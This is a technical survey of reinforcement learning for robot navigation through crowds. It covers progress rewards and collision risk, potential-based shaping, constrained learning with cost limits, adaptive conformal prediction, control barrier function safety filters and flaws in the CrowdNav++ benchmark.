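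A progress reward can discourage useful detours early in training. Suppose a robot has to back up a metre to get around a group of people. It loses 2 points immediately and regains them when it covers that metre again. If this takes five seconds, PPO with Li and Garcke's settings initially weights the regained points at only 29 percent when it scores the decision to back up, so they count for about 0.6 points against the 2 lost. The critic has to learn that the position behind the group is good before the detour looks worthwhile.

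Other intermediate rewards depend on the distance to people. Shen and colleagues penalise the robot when the gap to the nearest person is under 25 centimetres, and the penalty grows as the gap narrows, up to 2.5 points per step. At a gap of 5 centimetres the penalty is 2 points, so in ten steps at that distance the robot loses 20 points, the same as for a collision. A robot stuck beside someone could therefore lose more points by staying there than by hitting them.

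Some shaping terms reward considerate behaviour. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* describes a reward for yielding when a pedestrian crosses the robot's path. Its collision penalty is heavier if the pedestrian was visible ahead and the robot kept advancing when it should have stopped, and lighter if the robot stopped and someone walked into it. Zhou and colleagues reward paths without sudden changes in curvature, and they list earlier systems that penalise abrupt turns or hard acceleration.

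Rewards for yielding or driving smoothly are meant to change which behaviour is best. A progress reward is usually meant instead to help the robot learn to arrive safely, but it can also change how much risk is worth taking.

### Progress rewards and collision risk

Without the progress reward, the reward that Yao and colleagues use has a break-even probability of 33 percent against standing still. This calculation ignores discounting and their separate limit on intrusions.

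Now suppose the trip is 8 metres long and any collision happens after 7 metres. A robot that arrives earns 10 + 16 = 26 points. One that collides keeps 14 points for the progress it made, so its total is 14 − 20 = −6. The break-even probability p satisfies

26(1 − p) − 6p = 0, so p = 26/32 ≈ 81 percent

That is about the same as under CrowdNav's sparse reward, although the collision penalty here is eight times as large relative to the goal reward. The figure would be 57 percent even if the collision happened at the very start, because the progress reward also makes arriving more valuable. If the robot gets more than 10 metres closer to its goal before colliding, its total reward is positive, so even a certain collision scores better than not moving. With the 4 points per metre used by Shen and colleagues, this happens after only 5 metres, ignoring the small time penalty.

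The effect is much smaller when the robot can choose a slower, safer route, because it earns the progress reward either way. In the earlier example of a two-second detour, with γ at 0.99 per step, the break-even risk is 2.3 percent without the progress reward. A progress reward of 2 points per metre raises it to 3.5 percent if the robot approaches its goal at a steady rate along the safe route, and to 5.3 percent if the robot waits two seconds before setting off.

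A progress reward discourages standing still the most. This is useful early in training, but it becomes dangerous when the robot cannot get through a crowd safely before the time limit, because pushing on can then earn a higher score than waiting.

Trained policies collide far less often than these break-even figures. Shen and colleagues tested their policy among 20 ORCA pedestrians who, when they could see the robot, responded to it with a set average probability. The robot collided on 1 percent of trips when that probability was 0.7, 3 percent when it was 0.5 and 6 percent when it was 0.3. The researchers had gradually made the pedestrians less responsive during training, so the low collision rates cannot be attributed to the reward alone.

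### Potential-based shaping

A badly designed progress reward can teach a robot never to reach its goal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an early experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the learner for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

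Klassen explains the mistake with a simpler example. The learner loses 1 point for every move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forwards then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the learner gains a point each time it goes forwards and back. Without discounting, it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Deducting a further 3 points for every move back solves the problem, because the learner then loses 2 points each time it goes forwards and back.

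Shen and colleagues' reward has a similar loophole, because the progress term applies only when nobody is within 25 centimetres. A robot that backs up by 25 centimetres and ends up 24 centimetres from someone loses about 0.1 points instead of 1. If the person then moves away, the robot can earn 1 point by driving forwards again. There is no sign that the trained robot did this, and it had the shortest average travel time of all the methods in all three tests.

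Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to prevent such loops from paying. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher the closer the robot is to its goal. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted sum of these rewards is

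(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as N grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return changes by that same amount, so the added rewards don't change which policy is best.

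The same holds for each decision along the way. Klassen shows that shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by exactly Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. An ideal potential would equal V(s), the true value of each state under the best policy. The shaped value of every state would then be zero, and the robot could judge an action from its immediate consequences. Distance to the goal is only a rough substitute because it doesn't account for the people in between.

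Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other shaping reward of this type is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that some other forms do preserve it under additional conditions.

The progress reward of Yao and colleagues is almost potential-based. With a potential Φ of −2 points per metre of remaining distance, it equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the factor γ on the first term. The difference is small at each step. A robot that drives forwards for one step and back for the next gains 0.5 points and then loses 0.495 after discounting, a net gain of 0.005. A larger problem arises when a trip ends.

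### Why endings matter

Trips through a crowd end, however, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the total, and the robot's actions affect its size. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that each step normally subtracts the potential added by the step before, but nothing subtracts the potential added by the last step.

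*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The learner should choose the second, but with γ at 0.99 the shaped totals are 990 for the first and about 110 for the second, so it learns to choose the first. A collision close to the goal is similar because it combines a bad outcome with a high potential.

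Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in the state where a trip stops, even if it stops because of the time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential on trips that continue past it. Without discounting, any value would work if it were the same for every ending, because it would add the same amount to every trip. With discounting, a nonzero value would have a larger effect on shorter trips, so zero is the safe choice. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step is not enough, because differences in potential just before the ending can still change the result.

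In the 8-metre example, let the potential be 2 points for each metre the robot has gained since the start. It earns 14 points over the first 7 metres. If it then collides, the potential falls to zero and it loses all 14 again. The table gives the totals without discounting:

| Outcome | No progress reward | Ordinary progress reward | Potential-based reward, zero at every ending |
|---|---|---|---|
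| Arrives after 8 metres | 10 | 26 | 10 |
| Collides after 7 metres | −20 | −6 | −20 |
| Stands still until time runs out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break-even collision probability | 33% | 81% | 33% |

Setting the final potential to zero can hide how close a failed trip came to the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task in which the only reward is for reaching the goal. If the potential is zero at every ending, all failed trips from the same start have the same shaped return. A robot that runs out of time a metre from its goal gets the same return as one that never set off. The paper's method keeps the final potential, giving up the guarantee to try to speed up learning.

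The guarantee also doesn't cover how quickly a robot learns. Bahrpeyma describes an older result for simple learners that keep a table of values and choose actions by comparing values within a state. For these learners, potential-based shaping has the same effect as using Φ as the initial estimate of each state's value. A good estimate speeds up learning, but a poor one may slow it down.

Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to every potential measurably improved learning with neural networks, although in theory it should make no difference. In the 8-metre example, the robot loses 16 points of potential as it arrives, which outweighs the 10-point goal reward it receives at that moment. Lowering the potential by 16 everywhere except at the endings removes this loss, but then a robot that never moves receives 16 points when time runs out. Both versions rank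 complete trips in the same order, but a network may learn more easily from one than the other.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot. The potential-based version was only marginally faster to train, but its results depended less on the size of the shaping rewards. That could still save a good deal of work, since researchers often set reward weights by trial and error. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, for example, the researchers chose theirs through preliminary training runs.

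### PSS-Social in a dense crowd

*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* tests potential-based shaping in much denser crowds than those of CrowdNav++. Its method, PSS-Social, adds a shaping reward to the simulator's own reward. The potential is

Φ = −(weighted distance to the goal) − η × (weighted cost of closeness to people)

The penalty for being close to people depends on two zones around the robot. It rises steadily as a person approaches through the outer zone and exponentially in the inner zone. A factor η scales the penalty and gets smaller as more people come near. Without it, the penalties would add up in a dense crowd and could outweigh the reward for approaching the goal. The scaling also means that the reward penalizes closeness to any one person less in a crowd than in an otherwise empty room.

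The researchers trained the policies in an arena of 3 by 3 metres with 11 to 16 pedestrians and tested them with up to 21, or 2.3 people per square metre. Each policy trained for 12 million steps. Every test condition had 500 trips of up to 100 steps each, 100 for each of five random seeds. A trip continued after a collision, so the researchers counted it as a safe success only if the robot reached its goal without hitting anyone. The table gives safe success rates for three versions of the reward, with the same network and observations:

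| People in the arena | Simulator's reward | With shaping | With density-scaled shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 95.8% | 97.8% | 96.2% |
| 13 | 95.4% | 94.2% | 95.4% |
| 15 | 95.6% | 93.2% | 94.8% |
| 17 | 92.6% | 91.6% | 94.0% |
| 19 | 88.0% | 90.8% | 93.6% |
| 21 | 79.6% | 80.4% | 86.4% |

Shaping made little difference at the densities used in training. With 21 people, unscaled shaping added less than a point, while scaled shaping added almost seven. The simulator already gave rewards at every step and penalties for collisions, so the experiment measures the benefit of adding a second intermediate reward. It does not show how shaping compares with a purely sparse reward.

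The researchers describe the benefit in crowds of 17 to 21 as statistically significant, but at 17 people the scaled version was only 1.4 points ahead of the simulator's reward, less than the typical variation between seeds. At 21, the gap of 6.8 points is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with five seeds. They also compare PSS-Social with a recurrent policy that had the same observations but no shaping, which succeeded in 74.8 percent of trips with 21 people. This larger gap may be partly due to the different network.

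The researchers claim no formal guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. They note that the original theorem assumes a fully observed task, whereas their potential uses simulator information that the robot doesn't have. But the potentials along a path cancel regardless of what the robot can observe. Their published training procedure departs from the theorem more seriously by not setting the potential to zero at the end of a trip. A robot that finishes far from its goal or close to people therefore scores lower. This probably encourages good behaviour, but some of the improvement could come from a changed objective rather than from easier learning.

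The robot's observations affected its performance much more than the reward did. The network has a fixed number of input slots for pedestrians, sorted from nearest to farthest, and a cap limits how many of them the program fills. Removing the cap cut the safe success rate with 21 people from 86.4 to 2.0 percent. Real pedestrians then filled slots that had always contained the same placeholder value in training, and the program that rescales the inputs had never processed such values there. With up to 15 people, the scores with and without the cap were identical, so the problem arose only when the crowd was larger than in training. Sorting mattered at every density. In trips with 11 people, the robot succeeded 96.2 percent of the time with sorting and 39.0 percent without it.

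Good observations were also enough for the learned policy to beat ORCA in the densest crowd without additional shaping. ORCA scored 74.8 percent, about five points lower than the learned policy. SARL and DS-RNN, which the researchers retrained in the same arena, scored 9.8 and 12.0 percent.

PSS-Social reached its goal on more than 98 percent of trips at every density and rarely froze. With 21 people, this means that it hit at least one person before reaching the goal on more than a tenth of all trips.

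## Constraints, uncertainty estimates and safety filters

A designer who penalises collisions through the reward has to choose the penalty's weight without knowing how often the trained robot will collide. If the weight is too small, the robot can get more reward by taking risks, and if it is too large, the robot may learn to stand still. Constrained reinforcement learning instead lets the designer limit how much harm, such as collisions, is tolerable per trip, and the training program adjusts the weight until the robot stays within that limit.

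### How a limit replaces a weight

At every step, the simulator issues a cost as well as a reward. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average return among those that satisfy

average total cost per trip ≤ d

where d is the limit. Yao and colleagues use PPO-Lagrangian, an extension of PPO with one critic for reward and another for cost. Each action therefore gets two advantages: A_R measures how much more reward it brought than expected, and A_C how much more cost. The program combines them as

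A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps A on a similar scale as the price changes. After each round of training, the program updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average cost − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the robot exceeds its limit and falls while it stays below. At a price of zero, the robot trains on reward alone.

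Suppose cutting in front of someone has a reward advantage of 0.3 and a cost advantage of 0.2. With a Lagrange multiplier of 1, the combined advantage is +0.05, so training makes the manoeuvre more likely. If the average cost stays at 1.4, the limit is 0.4 and η is 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.1 per round and reaches 2 after ten rounds. The combined advantage is then about −0.03, so training starts to make the manoeuvre less likely.

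At any one moment, this amounts to ordinary learning with a penalty of weight λ, but the designer no longer has to guess the weight, which can be hard. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared limits with weights for a robot that follows one person through a crowd of 39 others. The robot had separate limits for falling behind, coming close to people and coming close to obstacles. With balanced limits, it hit a person on 10.7 percent of trips and lost the person it was following on 5.8 percent. With a tighter limit on closeness to people and a looser one on falling behind, these rates were 8.8 and 10.1 percent. Shifting the limits the other way gave 14.2 and 3.2 percent.

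They then trained the same network with all three penalties in a single reward. Doubling the penalty for getting close to people lowered the rate of collisions with people only from 12.9 to 12.8 percent. Doubling the penalty for falling behind left the average following distance at 2.26 metres and raised the collision rate to 15.4 percent. These results show that increasing a penalty's weight can have little of the intended effect. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because the researchers changed two limits at a time but only one weight, and they never more than doubled a weight.

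### Why not limit collisions directly?

As the policy improves, collisions become too rare for a limit on their number to guide learning, and the penalty weight would rise and fall largely by chance.

Yao and colleagues instead limit intrusions, which happen much more often. The robot enters the zone around a pedestrian's current position when the gap between them falls below 25 centimetres. Two more zones surround the pedestrian's predicted positions a quarter of a second and half a second later. The cost of a step is 2.5 times the depth, in metres, of the robot's deepest intrusion into any zone. A limit of 0.4 per trip therefore allows a total depth of 16 centimetres, for example 4 centimetres in each of four steps.

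The limit applies to the average over many trips, so it does not directly cap the number of collisions. A robot that touches someone is at least 25 centimetres inside the zone around that person, which incurs a cost of about 0.63. If nothing else incurred a cost, the robot could collide with someone on 64 percent of trips and still average 0.4. The collision penalty in the reward has to discourage such a policy. Yao and colleagues therefore say their method achieves "expected safety".

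### Zones that follow recent errors

The zones around predicted positions have to allow for forecast errors. Conformal prediction sets their size from past errors, without assuming anything about how the predictor works. For example, the radius could be the 90th smallest of 99 past errors. The next person would then be inside the zone with 90 percent probability, provided that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that the new error is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked by size. If people start hurrying, new errors tend to be larger than old ones, and the zone is too small.

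*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) removed this assumption by correcting the method after every forecast. In tests on stock market volatility, the ordinary method's intervals missed the true value far too often for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's intervals contained it close to the target 90 percent of the time.

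Yao and colleagues apply the correction to the radius itself. Once a person's actual position is known, the program compares the error with the radius it had set and updates

new radius = old radius + γ(miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the person was outside the zone and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate of 0.1, and γ is a step size. With γ at 0.05, a miss widens the zone by 4.5 centimetres and a hit narrows it by half a centimetre. The radius stops drifting when there are nine hits for every miss, which is 90 percent coverage. For a zone that starts at 10 centimetres, four updates might run as follows:

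| Radius | Actual error | Person inside the zone? | New radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 cm | 6 cm | Yes | 9.5 cm |
| 9.5 cm | 15 cm | No | 14.0 cm |
| 14.0 cm | 18 cm | No | 18.5 cm |
| 18.5 cm | 12 cm | Yes | 18.0 cm |

A larger step size makes the radius adapt faster but also fluctuate more. Yao and colleagues run three versions side by side, with step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and choose among them at random, favouring those that have recently done best. This variant comes from a follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), and does not require the user to know in advance how quickly conditions will change.

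In one test with the real robot, a person walked in a circle around it. The predictor failed to predict this motion, and the zones for the later forecast steps grew large. After the person stopped, the zones took about three seconds to shrink to almost nothing. In simulation, coverage was between 90 and 92 percent for each of the five forecast steps.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these figures suggest, because it concerns only the long run. For the original method, Gibbs and Candès proved that after T forecasts the observed miss rate differs from the target α by at most

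(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the method's initial setting. With their values of 0.1 for α₁ and 0.005 for γ, the bound is 181/T. Over a trip of 200 steps, it allows the miss rate to be off by 90 percentage points, so it provides almost no information. Getting the bound down to one percentage point takes about 18,000 forecasts, or 75 minutes at four forecasts a second. A step size of 0.05 would shorten this to about eight minutes. A robot in a crowd usually sees each person for a few seconds, and Yao and colleagues keep a separate estimate for every pedestrian.

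### What the constraint adds

Yao and colleagues compared three versions of their system, each trained three times. They tested every trained policy on 1,250 trips in the kind of crowd it had trained in.

| Version | Collision rate | Average trip time | Intrusion time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 7.3% | 12.9 s | 10.6% |
| With uncertainty estimates as input | 5.9% | 13.4 s | 8.8% |
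| With the estimates and the limit on intrusions | 2.9% | 17.5 s | 2.7% |

Giving the policy the size of the zones helped little, if at all. The improvement of 1.4 percentage points is about as large as the variation between training runs. Adding the limit halved the collision rate but made trips about four seconds longer.

The experiment does not separate the effect of the limit from that of the adaptive zones, because no version combined the limit with zones of fixed size. The same improvement might therefore be possible without conformal prediction. The full system did about as well when it assumed people would keep their current velocity instead of using a learned predictor, with collisions on 3.7 percent of trips.

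The researchers also trained the full system once with each of five limits, and the average cost settled close to the limit every time.

| Cost limit | Collision rate | Average trip time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8% | 18.5 s |
| 0.6 | 3.0% | 16.2 s |
| 0.8 | 5.4% | 13.6 s |
| 1.0 | 5.7% | 13.5 s |
| 1.2 | 6.2% | 13.0 s |

With the loosest limit, the robot performed much like the version with no limit. Most of the constraint's benefit therefore seems to come from making the robot take slower, wider routes. Going from the tightest limit to the loosest adds one collision for every 29 trips and saves about 160 seconds over those trips. Yao and colleagues recommend the lowest limit at which training still works. However, 0.6 looks attractive in their results because it saved more than two seconds per trip and added only three collisions in 1,250 trips, which could easily be chance. Each limit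 had only one training run, though, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

### When forecasts fail together

In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) retested the same system. In a familiar crowd, it collided on 2.7 percent of trips, close to the original result. They then sent 11 or 12 people across the robot's route at about 1.8 metres per second, and it collided on 26.8 percent of trips. In this test, the circular zones contained the person's next position only 77 percent of the time on average, and 52 percent at one moment ten seconds into the trip. Coverage fell when the risk of collision was high, partly because many forecasts went wrong at once and partly because the program caps each radius at one metre.

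Li and colleagues used ellipses instead of circles, stretching them in whichever direction recent forecast errors had been largest. Errors in forecasting a fast walker lie mostly along one direction, so a circle that covers them also blocks a lot of free space to either side. In the crossing and merging tests, the ellipses contained people's positions more often than the circles did and took up 60 percent less area on average.

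They also changed the quantity that drives the multiplier. An average can hide a few terrible trips, so their program compares the limit with the average cost of the worst 5 percent of recent trips. This quantity is the conditional value at risk, a measure that banks also use for rare large losses. The table gives collision rates in three unfamiliar crowds:

| Test | System of Yao and colleagues | New training, circles | New training, ellipses |
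|---|---|---|---|
| People cross the robot's route | 26.8% | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Two streams of people merge | 19.9% | 15.2% | 13.3% |
| Three-quarters of people speed up | 30.1% | 25.1% | 24.3% |

The ellipses helped most when people crossed from the sides. When people only sped up, nearly all the improvement came from the new training, which also uses a different cost formula. Even the best version hit someone on an eighth to a quarter of trips. In the familiar crowd, it was not clearly safer than the older system, and it got in people's way more often.

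### What coverage guarantees assume

The systems described so far use uncertainty estimates to train a policy. Other systems use them while the robot is moving, to plan around people and check the plan. These systems come with safety theorems, which rest on quite different assumptions.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) accounts for how people's movements depend on the robot's. The program first plans a path as if its forecasts of people's movements were perfect. It then simulates the crowd's reaction to that path several times, measures the forecast errors, and sets the zones the robot should avoid to cover 95 percent of them. It plans a new path around these zones, and can repeat the cycle until the path and zones stop changing.

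If N people are present and the forecast covers T steps, the theorem gives a probability of at least

1 − αNT

that the planned path avoids everyone, where α is the miss rate for one person at one step. It assumes that the cycle has converged, that a path around all the zones exists, and that real people's forecasting errors are exchangeable with the simulated ones. In the main tests α was 0.05, N was 10 and T was 5, so the guaranteed probability is at least −1.5. Since no probability is below zero, the theorem guarantees nothing there. A 95 percent guarantee for ten people would need an α of 0.001. It would take about 1,000 simulated errors to estimate such a rare miss, and the resulting zones would probably leave the robot fewer possible paths.

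In practice, 93 percent of forecasts stayed within their zones for all five steps, compared with 85 percent for an older method that calibrates its zones on a crowd without a robot. This did not reduce failures. The robot succeeded on 98 of 100 trips with the new method, and on 99 with either the older method or ORCA. ORCA also controlled the people in both the tests and the planner's own simulations, which made the exchangeability assumption unusually easy to satisfy. Huang and colleagues expect calibration to be harder with real people.

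*CoCoNav* does not need to simulate how people react. It updates its error bounds from what people do, as adaptive conformal inference does. Its planner treats the zones as places to avoid if possible, so it can always produce a path. A separate program then checks every step of that path against the zones. If the path fails, the program checks alternatives such as holding still, slowing down or turning while braking. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway and the program records that no action could be certified.

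The *CoCoNav* theorem limits how often the robot comes too close to someone. Over a long period, the share of such steps is at most the sum of four terms:

target miss rate + start-up term + share of steps with an undetected person + share of steps with no certified action

The start-up term shrinks so slowly that going from 1,000 steps to a million only about halves it. The last two terms have no upper limit. If the tracker loses people half the time, the theorem still holds but gives almost no safety guarantee. The calibration also leaves out errors in measuring people's positions.

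The theorems fail in different situations. Huang and colleagues' theorem applies to the next few steps but depends on an accurate simulation of people. The *CoCoNav* theorem makes no assumption about how people walk, but it covers a long-run average, so errors can still cluster in a single encounter.

In simulation, *CoCoNav* collided in at most one of ten trials in each setting, with up to 12 pedestrians in a 10-by-10-metre area. Ten trials are too few for a precise rate, and in a separate test with the same type of crowd and number of people, it collided in two of ten trials instead of one. The results still support checking paths after planning them. *CoCoNav* always reached its goal, while a planner that had to keep out of every zone did so in only 20 percent of trials because the zones often left it no path.

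### Control barrier functions

A safety filter is a program that checks each action just before the robot carries it out and changes the action if necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function (CBF). This is a function h of the robot's situation that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the edge of safety. A common condition is

dh/dt ≥ −kh

where k is a positive constant. If h is the gap between the robot and a person, the condition means that the gap may close no faster than k times its current size. With k at 1 per second, the robot and the person may approach each other at 1 metre per second when they are a metre apart, but at only 0.1 metres per second when they are 10 centimetres apart. As long as the condition holds, the gap can shrink towards zero but never reach it. A larger k allows the robot to come close quickly and brake late.

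The filter looks for the permitted action nearest to the policy's choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as

minimise |u − u_policy|², subject to the barrier condition

where u is the action the robot will carry out. Suppose someone is standing 0.6 metres ahead, and the policy commands 1 metre per second forwards and 0.2 metres per second sideways. With k at 1, the filter reduces the forward speed to 0.6 and leaves the sideways speed alone. For a robot that commands its velocity directly, each nearby person permits the velocities on one side of a straight line, much as in ORCA, but the filter stays as close as possible to the policy's choice and not to a velocity that points at the goal.

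Kim distinguishes a candidate barrier function, which only has to be positive when the robot is clear of people, from a valid one. To be valid, the function must also leave the robot some action that satisfies the condition in every situation it counts as safe. The plain gap between robot and person is not valid at the speeds used in CrowdNav++. If someone walks straight at the robot at 1.5 metres per second and k is 1, the robot must back away at 0.5 metres per second when the gap is one metre. Once the gap is below half a metre, the robot would have to exceed its top speed of 1 metre per second. Raising k to 5 only delays this until the gap is below 10 centimetres.

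### A barrier function in a crowd

Kim trained two policies for a simulated robot that commands its velocity directly. One had a reward like CrowdNav's, and the other had an additional penalty for violating the barrier condition. He tested both with and without the same run-time filter, on 500 trips for each crowd size. With 20 moving obstacles, the collision rates were:

| Training reward | Without a filter | With a filter |
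|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| With barrier penalty | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The filter reduced collisions more than the barrier penalty did. For the ordinary policy, it prevented 43 of 97 collisions, far more than chance would explain. The penalty's benefit is less certain, because the 3.8-point difference could plausibly be chance and only one policy of each kind was trained. With the filter in place, the penalty changed the total by only five collisions in 500 trips. Success and collision rates add up to 100 percent in all four cases, so no trips timed out and the filter did not make the robot freeze.

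Colliding on about a tenth of trips is still poor for a method that people associate with guarantees. Kim offers several explanations but does not measure how much each contributes.

The conditions for different people can conflict. Suppose two people approach the robot from opposite sides at 1 metre per second, each with a gap of 0.4 metres. With k at 1, the robot must move away from each person at 0.6 metres per second, which is impossible. The robot's speed limit can also rule out every action that the conditions permit, as in the fast walker example.

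The filter also updates only once per time step, whereas the mathematical argument assumes the condition holds continuously. Kim's robot keeps each command for a tenth of a second. With k at 5, the filter allows a robot to drive at 1 metre per second towards someone standing 20 centimetres away. If that person starts walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second just after the calculation, the gap closes by up to 25 centimetres before the next one, and they collide. *Can I join you?* (2026), which uses a similar filter for humanoid robots, also holds each command between updates, and describes the filter as improving safety without guaranteeing it.

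A filter can also leave a robot stuck. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) added a filter to a simple controller for a robot moving among five fixed, oval obstacles. The combination had three stable points away from the goal where the robot would stop and stay. Training the controller together with the filter removed them. Moving pedestrians may free a stuck robot or trap it again.

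Another approach uses the filter during training, so that the policy learns to act safely by itself. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and de Sa (2025) filter the robot's actions during training and add a barrier term to the reward. They report that the trained policy can then work safely without a run-time filter, and demonstrate this in navigation tasks and on a humanoid robot. Kim trained a policy with their barrier term but did not filter its actions during training, and it still collided on 15.6 percent of trips without a run-time filter. This result is a reason for caution, though it does not fully test their method.

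### Informed by safety or proved safe

Kim calls a policy "safety-informed" if its training discouraged dangerous actions but left them available. All the trained policies in this section fit this definition, including the constrained ones, whose multipliers and cost critics operate only during training. Once the robot is in use, nothing stops the network from choosing an action that leads to a collision, even if its collision rate in tests was low.

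Kim defines a system as safe only if it can never leave a set of safe situations once it has started inside. A run-time filter can provide this, but only if its condition can always be met within the robot's real speed and acceleration limits. Kim criticises papers that assume, without checking this, that a safe action always exists and then conclude that the robot is safe, because this reasoning is circular.

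A pedestrian who walks faster than the robot could always catch up with it, so in a crowd such a proof must also assume limits on how people behave, or else establish something weaker, such as that the robot will have stopped before anyone reaches it. Even this weaker guarantee would force the robot to drive very slowly in a dense crowd, as in the earlier braking example.

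## What benchmark scores show

Proving that a robot is safe in a dense crowd requires strong assumptions about people or a very slow robot, so the evidence for a learned policy's safety usually comes from test scores. The best-known scores come from the CrowdNav++ benchmark, where a robot crosses a 12-by-12-metre square among 20 simulated people. Liu and colleagues reported an 87.0 percent success rate for the version of their policy that assumes people keep their current velocity. Li and Garcke found that the robot had left the square in about one in six of that policy's successful trips.

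### Going around the crowd

The original floor has no walls, and the simulated people choose destinations inside the square, so the space outside it is usually empty. A robot that leaves the square, passes the crowd and comes back in to reach its goal counts as successful. Li and Garcke retrained the learned policies on their walled floor, where leaving counts as a collision. The third column of figures in the table is the original success rate multiplied by the share of successful trips that stayed inside the square.

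| Robot | Success, no walls | Successful trips that left the square | Success without leaving | Success with walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 69.0% | 31.8% | 47.1% | 47.0% |
| CrowdNav++ | 87.0% | 16.1% | 73.0% | 74.5% |
| Diffusion policy, one step | 86.2% | 18.7% | 70.1% | 73.7% |
| Diffusion policy, five steps | 90.6% | 19.8% | 72.7% | 84.7% |

The walls lowered CrowdNav++'s success rate by 12.5 points, even though it had trained with them. Its new success rate is barely higher than the share of trips it had completed without leaving the open square, so retraining seems to have recovered few of the trips it had completed by going outside.

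The flaw also affects comparisons between policies. On the open floor, the five-step diffusion policy was 3.6 points ahead of CrowdNav++. That lead disappears if only trips that stayed inside count as successes. This count is a little unfair to both policies, since neither had any reason to stay inside. With walls in training and testing, the five-step policy was 10.2 points ahead. (The text of the paper says 11.7, but the figures in its table give 10.2.)

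Going around a crowd is often right, as it is for a delivery robot on an open plaza, but a pavement may have a road beside it, and a corridor has walls. A success rate that includes these detours does not measure how well a robot moves among people. Other results on the open floor may have the same problem. Yao and colleagues describe one episode in which their robot moved out of the crowd from the start. Its average path across episodes was 24.3 metres, compared with 20.7 for CrowdNav++, and some of its detours may have run outside the square.

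For the walled benchmark, Li and Garcke do not divide the failures into collisions with people, collisions with walls and timeouts. The five-step policy failed on 15.3 percent of trips, but it could have hit a person on far fewer.

The published times and distances also need checking. The robot's stated top speed is 1 metre per second, so its average path in metres should never exceed its average time in seconds. With walls, the five-step policy averaged 20.6 metres in 10.9 seconds, or 1.9 metres per second. Liu and colleagues' original figures for CrowdNav++ work out to about 1.4 metres per second, as do Yao and colleagues' figures for their full system. Either the robots moved faster than the papers state, or the averages do not match their labels. Small differences in trip time on this benchmark mean little until someone explains the mismatch.

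### Planning five steps and taking one

The diffusion policy starts each decision with ten random numbers, two for each of its five planned velocities. Its network removes noise from them in ten rounds, using the positions of the robot and the people around it. The robot then carries out only the first velocity.

During reinforcement learning, each round of noise removal counts as a small decision. If the robot's move is better than the critic predicted, the update makes all the rounds that produced it more likely, with slightly less weight on the early, noisier ones.

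Planning five steps helps even though the robot discards four of them. Li and Garcke explain this by saying that passing someone on the left or slipping through a gap takes several moves, and a first move chosen as part of such a manoeuvre is more useful than one chosen alone. In one of their example episodes, the planned path bent around approaching people, shortened in the densest part of the crowd and lengthened again once the robot was through. When they sampled several plans from the same observation, some led through different gaps and others slowed the robot down.

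The much lower score of the one-step version with walls supports this explanation. That version also began by imitating ORCA, so demonstrations alone cannot explain the five-step policy's advantage over CrowdNav++. But nothing makes consecutive plans agree, so Li and Garcke suggest adding a training objective that rewards consistency. They also note that removing noise in several rounds takes more computation than producing a velocity in one pass.

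### What a few hundred trips can establish

A robot that completes a test without a collision may still collide on later trips. If the true probability of a collision per trip is p, the chance of completing n independent trips without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest collision probability compatible with a collision-free test at 95 percent confidence, which is roughly 3/n.

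The table gives this limit for several test sizes. The last column shows the uncertainty when a robot collides on about a tenth of its trips.

| Test trips | Highest plausible rate after no collisions | Uncertainty around a measured rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.60% | ±2.6 points |
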